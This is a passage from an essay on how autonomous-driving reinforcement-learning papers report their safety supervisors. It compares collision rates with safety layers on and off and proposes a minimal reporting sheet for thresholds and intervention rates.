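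Papers may leave out details about their supervisors because the field's usual metrics and checklists don't require them. Researchers tend to report what others report so that results can be compared. The absence of intervention rate from Delavari and colleagues' table is consistent with this, but the metric may instead be uncommon because few researchers have found it useful.

Publication checklists don't ensure that papers fully describe their supervisors. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) includes a completed checklist with four questions about experiments, which cover code and data, training details, error bars and computing resources. None could be read as requiring an intervention rate, though a strict reader could argue that "all the training details" includes a supervisor's thresholds and what the algorithm stores.

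**Commercial secrecy.** Companies that sell automated driving have an obvious reason to keep their thresholds private, and the robotaxi makers disclose few. Secrecy doesn't easily explain the gaps in Baheri and colleagues' paper. Ford funded the work and employed three of the six authors, but those three, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, published the original supervisor's thresholds in the same year. Secrecy also doesn't easily explain the gaps in publicly funded work, such as Kuutti and colleagues' study, which a British research council supported.

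Of the explanations for missing thresholds, borrowing by citation has the most direct evidence. Convention is the most plausible explanation for the missing intervention rate, because the rate is missing from papers that differ in length, funding, and how much importance they give the supervisor. This is an inference from a few papers, and interviews with researchers could easily overturn it.

### Was it the policy or the supervisor?

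Researchers could reply that a paper about learning doesn't need to document every part of the experiment. Few papers describe the simulator's physics in detail, and readers who care about the supervisor can look it up elsewhere.

A paper can reasonably leave out how often its supervisor intervened during training if it tests the policy alone. Kuutti and colleagues switched their safety cages off for all their tests, so their finding that the policy had learned to follow a car does not depend on that number. Anyone repeating the training would still need to know which action the algorithm stored.

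When a paper reports only the collision rate with the supervisor on, readers can't tell how safe the policy is without it. Suppose one policy proposes an unsafe action in one decision out of 1,000, and its supervisor misses 1% of these. Another policy proposes an unsafe action in one decision out of ten, but its supervisor misses only one in 10,000 of them. In both cases, an unsafe action gets through once in 100,000 decisions, but the first policy drives fairly well by itself, while the second is dangerous and depends on an excellent supervisor.

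Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained policies with and without their safety layer, then tested each policy with and without the layer on recorded highway traffic. The table gives the share of test scenarios that ended in a collision.

| Policy | Safety layer on | Safety layer off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the layer, network with memory | 0% | 23% |
| Trained with the layer, network without memory | 0% | 27% |
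| Trained without the layer, network with memory | 0% | 1.3% |
| Trained without the layer, network without memory | 0% | 0.8% |

All four policies looked equally safe with the safety layer on, but when it was off, those trained with it crashed about 20 to 30 times as often as the others and reached their goal 25% and 62% less often. They had not learned to avoid the collisions that the layer had been preventing. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff attribute this to a lack of experience with dangerous situations and conclude that the layer has to stay on when the car is in use.

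When the researchers added the layer to policies trained without it, those policies remained as safe as before and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, matching the better of the two policies trained with it. In this experiment, training under supervision did not produce a better driver, with or without the layer. Its benefits were fewer training steps and no collisions during training, which would matter more on a real road than in a simulator.

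Kuutti and colleagues' car-following policies, by contrast, drove without collisions after the cages were removed. One likely reason is that the cages penalised unsafe proposals, whereas masking prevents them, so nothing corrects a masked policy's preference for unsafe manoeuvres. Following one car in one lane is also easier than changing lanes in traffic. If both studies had reported only "no collisions during training", a reader would not have known that only Kuutti and colleagues' policies could drive without a supervisor.

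In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training the policy raised the success rate far more than adding the safety layer did. On left turns in CARLA, the layer raised the success rate of a policy that acts at random only from 37.5% to 39.4%. A trained policy without the layer reached 88.6%, and one trained with it reached 89.1%. In a simpler simulator, adding the layer to an already trained policy raised its success rate from 94.5% to 94.9%. If each figure comes from 1,000 drives, as in the paper's main comparison, that is four more successes, which could easily be chance.

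When the layer was also active during training in the simpler simulator, the policy succeeded in 98.3% of drives. Chance in the test drives would not explain a gain this large, although training runs can also vary. The layer may have helped more by guiding learning than by stopping collisions, as one would expect from a check that acts a tenth of a second before impact.

A comparison of a policy with and without its filter has to keep everything else the same. Jun and Joa prove that their filter reduces the policy's performance by at most an amount proportional to √δ, where δ measures how far the filtered policy can depart from the original one. Measuring δ would have shown how strongly the filter intervenes, but they compare returns instead. The policy's average return was 528 without the filter and 366 with it, when the filter looked two seconds ahead and a wall blocked the preferred parking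 spaces. But the unfiltered policy drove in an empty car park, so part of the difference comes from the obstacles. They also list the unfiltered policy as one of four configurations and show it colliding in two example drives, but their results table has no row for it, so a reader can't tell how many of the 100 scenarios would have ended in a crash without the filter.

Cars with more than one safety system need more runs to separate what each system contributes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tests a shield in a scene with 20 random arrangements of pedestrians, running each for 20 seconds with only the shield, with only a standard automatic emergency brake, and with both. When both are on and they disagree, the emergency brake takes priority. A fourth run with both off would also show how many collisions the driving software would cause by itself.

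An intervention rate can't replace these tests. The formula at the start of this section averages over the states that the supervised car visits, and a good supervisor keeps the car out of dangerous ones. A policy could therefore have a low rate and still drive badly as soon as it reached a state it had never seen. The rate also counts false alarms as policy mistakes. In a simulator, researchers can separate false alarms from real mistakes by saving the state at each intervention, carrying out the rejected action in a copy, and counting how often it leads to a crash.

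### A minimal reporting sheet

The ten details fit on less than a page. For supervisors that use masking, researchers can replace the intervention rate with how often the mask removed the policy's highest-ranked action and how often it removed every action.

Here is the sheet for the highway supervisor by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their errors | State of the car and of surrounding vehicles, with a sensing range of 150 m, from recorded traffic. Errors not stated. |
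| Rule and thresholds | A manoeuvre passes if the car's path never overlaps an area that another vehicle could occupy and ends in a state that is safe to remain in. Maximum braking 11.5 m/s². |
| Horizon and update rate | Up to 2.7 s, followed by full braking. Traffic data every 0.04 s; interval between decisions not stated. |
| Model of other drivers | Any movement within physical limits and traffic rules. Values of the limits not stated. |
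| Replacement action | None. The policy chooses among manoeuvres that have passed. |
| When no action passes | A cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over. |
| Intervention rate | Not stated, either for masked manoeuvres or for the cruise controller. |
| Stored for learning | The manoeuvre chosen after masking, which is also the one the car carries out. |
| Supervisor on and off | On: no collisions. Off: 23–27% for policies trained with the layer, about 1% for those trained without it. |
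| Code | No link in the paper. |
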